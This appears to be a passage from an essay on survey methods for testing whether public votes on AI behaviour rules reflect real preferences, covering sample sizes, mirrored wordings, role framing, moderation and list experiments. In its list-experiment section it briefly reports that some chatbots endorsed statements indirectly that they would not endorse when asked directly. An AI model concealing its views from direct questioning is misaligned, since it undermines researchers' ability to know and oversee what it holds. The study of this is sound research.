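A researcher can test whether the instructions or seed statements produced a majority by changing them for a random half of the participants and checking whether there is still a majority. To compare the halves, she should show every participant the same few target statements, such as "The AI should refuse to write a message meant to make someone feel worthless", because comment routing would otherwise decide who sees them.

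### How many people a test needs

Suppose 85% of people agree with a target statement after reading the original instructions, and the researcher wants to know whether different instructions would lower that to 75%. By the usual convention, she accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Those two choices supply the 1.96 and the 0.84 in the formula for the number of people in each group:

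$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\,(0.1275+0.1875)}{0.01}\approx 247$$

So she needs about 250 people in each group. To detect a fall from 85% to 80%, she would need about 900 per group. About 60 per group would be enough to detect a fall from 86% to 65%, which is as large as the gap Rugg found between "forbid" and "not allow".

Collective Constitutional AI had 1,002 participants, enough for four groups of 250. But the average statement received 139 votes. Splitting those between two groups would leave about 70 in each, enough to detect a fall of about 20 percentage points but not one much smaller.

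Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that agreement is stable. With 250 people per group and 85% agreement in both, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so a study could miss a real shift of five points. If there were no true difference, a study would need about 870 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is under five points.

### Different seeds

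A researcher could test the effect of seeds by randomly assigning people to separate Polis conversations. Some conversations would start with the original 21 seeds, some with those seeds plus a permissive counterpart to each prohibition, and some with no seeds about insults, hatred or cruelty. The researcher would then compare votes on the target statements and have people who don't know which seeds were used sort the statements that participants wrote.

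If participants who saw no seeds about cruelty still write rules against it, and agree with the target statements about as often as everyone else, the concern was probably their own. This would be less likely if most of the prohibitions disappeared when the seeds were removed, or if people proposed exceptions for fiction only after seeing a permissive seed.

This test needs more people than the formula gives, because participants in a conversation read one another's statements and one early writer can influence everyone. If differences between conversations explain just 2% of the variation in votes, a test with 50 people per conversation needs about twice as many participants, which means ten conversations for each set of seeds.

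In *Effects of Comment Curation and Opposition on Coherence in Online Policy Discussion*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment. They gave priority to comments either for or against a policy proposal and examined how well people's contributions stuck to the existing topics. Supporters and opponents reacted unequally to seeing comments they disagreed with. Researchers testing seed statements should therefore ask for people's views beforehand. A permissive seed might embolden the man with the racist jokes and make the father more guarded, and the average would hide both effects.

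OpenAI's exercise would be easier to test, because participants never saw one another's criteria. A study could ask half of them to write their own criteria before seeing the six ready-made ones. Hitzig and colleagues call for sensitivity analyses of a different step, in which language models clean and condense the criteria.

The PRISM survey provides a rough comparison without seed statements. Participants described in their own words how an AI should behave, in about 40 words on average, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats their answers as "top of mind" preferences. But PRISM asked for "characteristics, personality traits or features", which invites different answers from a request for rules. The samples also differed, so comparing PRISM's answers with the public's constitution would not separate the effect of the seed statements from the effects of the question and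 the sample.

### Mirrored wordings

In a split-ballot test of wording, half the participants would vote on "The AI should refuse to write racist jokes" and half on "The AI should be allowed to write racist jokes". If 85% agree with the first and about 85% disagree with the second, the wording isn't producing the majority. If only 60% disagree with the second, up to 25 points of the majority depend on the wording.

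The two versions aren't perfect opposites, because someone might think a company should be free to offer such jokes and still hope the chatbot refuses. A third version, "The AI should write racist jokes if a user asks", would help identify people with that view.

Some evidence of this kind exists for judgments of harm. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent in meaning. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version of it. In a small survey the researchers ran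 themselves, about 13% of people gave inconsistent ratings to equivalent content.

There were only three pairs, and people rated requests rather than voting on principles. Still, most ratings hardly changed, which gives modest support for treating such judgments as preferences.

### Rule-makers and users

To test whether the role that the instructions give people affects their judgments, the researcher could tell half the participants that they are choosing rules for a chatbot for millions of people, and the other half that they are setting up a chatbot only they will use. Everyone would then judge the same requests, including the cruel message, the private joke and the villain's dialogue.

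If people in both roles want the chatbot to refuse the cruel message, they want it to refuse even when the choice doesn't affect anyone else's access. If they want this mostly as rule-makers, the original votes were largely about other people. That would count against the claim that citizens want their own hostile wishes excluded, but the rule-makers' answers could still be sincere.

Asking the same people in both roles would be better still, because group totals can hide changes of mind. If 10% of people switch from yes to no and another 10% switch the other way, the totals stay the same. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) varied the design of six classic political science experiments with 13,163 US adults. They favour measuring the same people more than once for most such research, and cite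 earlier work that found this greatly improves precision without biasing the results. A participant who notices the change of role may try to look consistent. If the researcher randomises which role comes first, she can check for this by analysing only the first answers.

### Putting a price on exclusion

Few people have a reason to reject a rule that seems to have no drawbacks. A researcher could state the drawbacks, for example by telling participants that a rule against slurs would also stop a novelist from writing a racist villain and a teacher from quoting a historical speech. She could then randomly vary how many requests like these the rule blocks for every ten hateful ones.

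| Legitimate requests blocked per ten hateful ones | Agreement, public A | Agreement, public B |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 85% | 85% |
| One | 83% | 66% |
| Five | 78% | 41% |
| Ten | 71% | 24% |

These made-up publics have identical results in the first row. Public A would give up a lot to exclude hateful content, while Public B would exclude it only if that meant giving up little. A developer who read the 85% as support for a strict filter would be wrong about most of Public B. The question should also describe what happens without the rule, such as how many people would receive hateful messages, because leaving this out will bias answers towards permission.

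Researchers already use choices of this type to study opinion on AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between two proposed regulations. The survey randomly varied whether each one aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) had people choose between pairs of AI systems for medical treatment, bank loans or education, described in terms of 11 ethical principles. A similar study of chatbots could vary whether the chatbot writes cruel messages, whether it writes dark fiction, and how often it mistakenly refuses harmless requests.

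*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of PRISM, gives another reason to ask about concrete consequences. It found that what people said they cared about in an AI matched how they perceived its responses, but on average had almost no relation to measurable features of the text that were meant to represent those priorities. People who asked for something more specific, a certain length, did tend to reward it. PRISM contains very little hateful content, so it is only a guess that "avoid hate" behaves like the other general priorities.

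### An unmoderated comparison group

To find out what moderation removes, an organizer could run two groups with the same instructions and seed statements. Moderators would apply the usual rules in one group. In the other, they wouldn't reject submissions for being hateful or offensive, but would send those submissions only to separately recruited raters who had read a description of the material and agreed to see it.

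If about 2% of raters agree with each hostile request, moderation hid very little. If 12% or 30% agree, the published votes made the public look more united against such requests than it is.

Polis exports include rejected statements, so a researcher could run a cheaper version of the study by asking willing people to rate the rejected statements from a past exercise.

People who volunteer to read abuse may not be typical, since some will have volunteered because it doesn't bother them. The organizer can check this by having everyone, including those who decline, vote on a few politely worded requests for offensive content. If 30% of the volunteers agree with these requests and only 10% of the others do, the volunteers' votes overstate support.

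The harm to raters is a more serious problem than the bias. People from the groups that the statements attack would be harmed most, but a panel that excluded them couldn't represent the public. Raters should be able to skip a category or stop at any point without losing pay. Most of them could vote on neutral rewordings while a small number vote on the originals, to check whether rewording changes the level of support. Moderators would still have to remove threats, private information and anything illegal, so even this group would be partly moderated, and the organizer should report how much.

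Organised groups might also exploit an unmoderated exercise. Fifty people from one message board could submit a thousand hostile statements and then circulate them as what the public told an AI company. Separate raters would limit the damage, because the number of submissions doesn't change how the raters vote. Personal invitations and a cap on submissions would also help. The organiser could also publish the rewordings and give the originals only to researchers who ask, although that would make the exercise harder for outsiders to check.

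I think the politely worded requests should come first. If almost nobody agrees with them, there is less reason to expose anyone to the originals.

### List experiments

Some people might hide a socially unacceptable wish even in an anonymous survey. A list experiment lets them admit to it by reporting how many items on a list apply to them, without saying which.

*Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) reprints the questions from a well-known example, the 1991 National Race and Politics Survey. Interviewers read out a list of things that sometimes make people angry and asked how many of them upset the respondent. One random group heard three items, about a higher petrol tax, athletes' million-dollar salaries and corporate pollution. Another heard the same three plus "a black family moving next door to you". Since the groups were otherwise alike, the difference between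 their average counts estimates the share of people upset by the fourth item.

Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens (1997), in *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"*, used this measure to test the common finding that white southerners' racial attitudes had come to resemble those of other Americans. White southerners were upset by an average of 1.95 items on the three-item list and 2.37 on the four-item list, so about 42% were upset by the idea of a black family next door. They concluded that racial prejudice was still high in the South.

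A version for chatbots could ask people how many of these things they would like a chatbot to do: plan a week's meals, write a poem in Latin, settle an argument about football, and, for half the sample, write a cruel message to someone they dislike. Anyone who answers "four" reveals that they want the cruel message, so at least one of the first three items should be something few people want. Adding the cruel message also must not change how people answer the other items.

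The main cost is precision. With 1,000 people in two equal groups, and counts with a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}}\approx 0.12$$

or about 12 percentage points. If 12% of people want the cruel message, the interval might run from zero to 24%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about two points. Giving everyone two lists, with the cruel message in only one of them, roughly halves the variance and brings the margin down to about nine points. Getting it to four with a single list would take about 9,600 people.

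People may not lie enough when asked directly to justify the loss of precision. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same topics. The answers typically differed by less than 10 points, though the gap was larger for some topics, such as support for authoritarian governments. Direct questions gave estimates of racial prejudice about four points higher than lists did, the opposite of what concealment would produce. The corrected interval in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* runs from −2.4 to 9.5 points, so there may be no difference. A high figure from a list, like the one for white southerners, is evidence of concealment only if a direct question gives a lower one.

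According to the errata, with a sample of 1,000, a direct question gives a more accurate estimate than an indirect one unless its bias exceeds 5.6 points. Asking directly is therefore the better choice for an organizer with a normal budget.

List experiments hide people's answers from the researcher but not from themselves, so a man who doesn't want to admit to himself that he enjoys cruelty may leave it out of his count. Blair and colleagues also assume that each person has a true answer to hide, but someone who constructs a preference while answering has no earlier one for the list to uncover.

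Researchers have used list experiments in work on AI, but the respondents were models, so the results don't indicate what citizens conceal. In *Hidden Topics* (2026), versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini endorsed some statements through lists but not when asked directly, while GPT-5's answers differed little between the two methods.

### Asking about the filter itself

None of the target statements so far mentions how much weight a wish should have. An organizer could ask about that directly, with statements such as:

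- "If I ask an AI to help me hurt someone out of spite, it should refuse."
- "When an AI works out what people want, it should ignore my wish for someone else to suffer."
- "When an AI works out what people want, it should ignore other people's wishes for someone to suffer."

Only the second and third are about a preference filter. If agreement is high for the first and much lower for the others, people want a rule about behaviour rather than a filter. If agreement is high for the third but not the second, they want a filter for everyone else.

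The organizer could also replace the yes-or-no question by asking whether such wishes should count fully, count less, or not count at all. Only the last answer supports a filter in Harsanyi's sense. And she could use the playground case from the previous section and ask whether the AI should ignore residents' dislike of their immigrant neighbours when it recommends a site. Nobody in that case asks for offensive text, so a participant who says yes can't simply be objecting to offensive language.

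Most participants will feel they have no such wishes, so they can easily agree that the AI should ignore them. The organizer should therefore also ask whether people have ever wanted a chatbot's help in hurting someone, and look separately at those who say yes. If 12% of 1,000 people say yes, she will have a group of 120 and a margin of error of about nine points. This is crude, but these people's answers matter most, and they can't be identified from the votes on general rules. If 90 of the 120 say that the AI should ignore the wish, that would be better evidence that citizens themselves want a filter than 900 votes against cruelty.

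### Agreement that survives a change of frame

These experiments can show whether people give the same answer under several frames. For example, a researcher could combine the two roles with the mirrored wordings and measure the share of people who give the restrictive answer in each combination. The experiments can't show what people would say without any frame, because no set of instructions or seed statements is neutral.

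| Role and wording | Restrictive answers, public C | Restrictive answers, public D |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker, "should refuse" | 85% | 85% |
| Rule-maker, "should be allowed to" | 82% | 63% |
| User, "should refuse" | 81% | 58% |
| User, "should be allowed to" | 79% | 37% |

An exercise that used only the first version would report 85% for both publics. Surveying ten times as many people would make that figure more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two publics. The other three rows do, because habits of agreement, civic caution and the choice of verb each affect some answers and not others. Something else must be keeping the answers steady in public C, most likely a real preference.

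Ghafouri and colleagues similarly regard a preference as more likely to be genuine if it is stable over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what the person chooses. They also point out that consistency can't reveal when a person understands a question differently from the researcher. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will still answer consistently. Stable agreement that an AI shouldn't be "hateful" could hide the same problem, so the target statements should include specific jokes and messages.

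Researchers should also be careful about dropping people who fail the test. In the harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. It may be partly arithmetic, since a rater who scores everything between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by more than 10 points. Either way, keeping only the stable answers might make the public look stricter than it is. It seems better to count everyone and report how much the totals change when those who fail are excluded.

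The standard also depends on which frames the organizer tries. Four versions written by people who favour exclusion could all produce 85% support, and a sufficiently slanted question could eliminate almost any majority. To address this, the organizer could have a supporter and an opponent of exclusion each write a version that the other accepts as fair before anyone votes, then publish both the lowest and highest levels of support.
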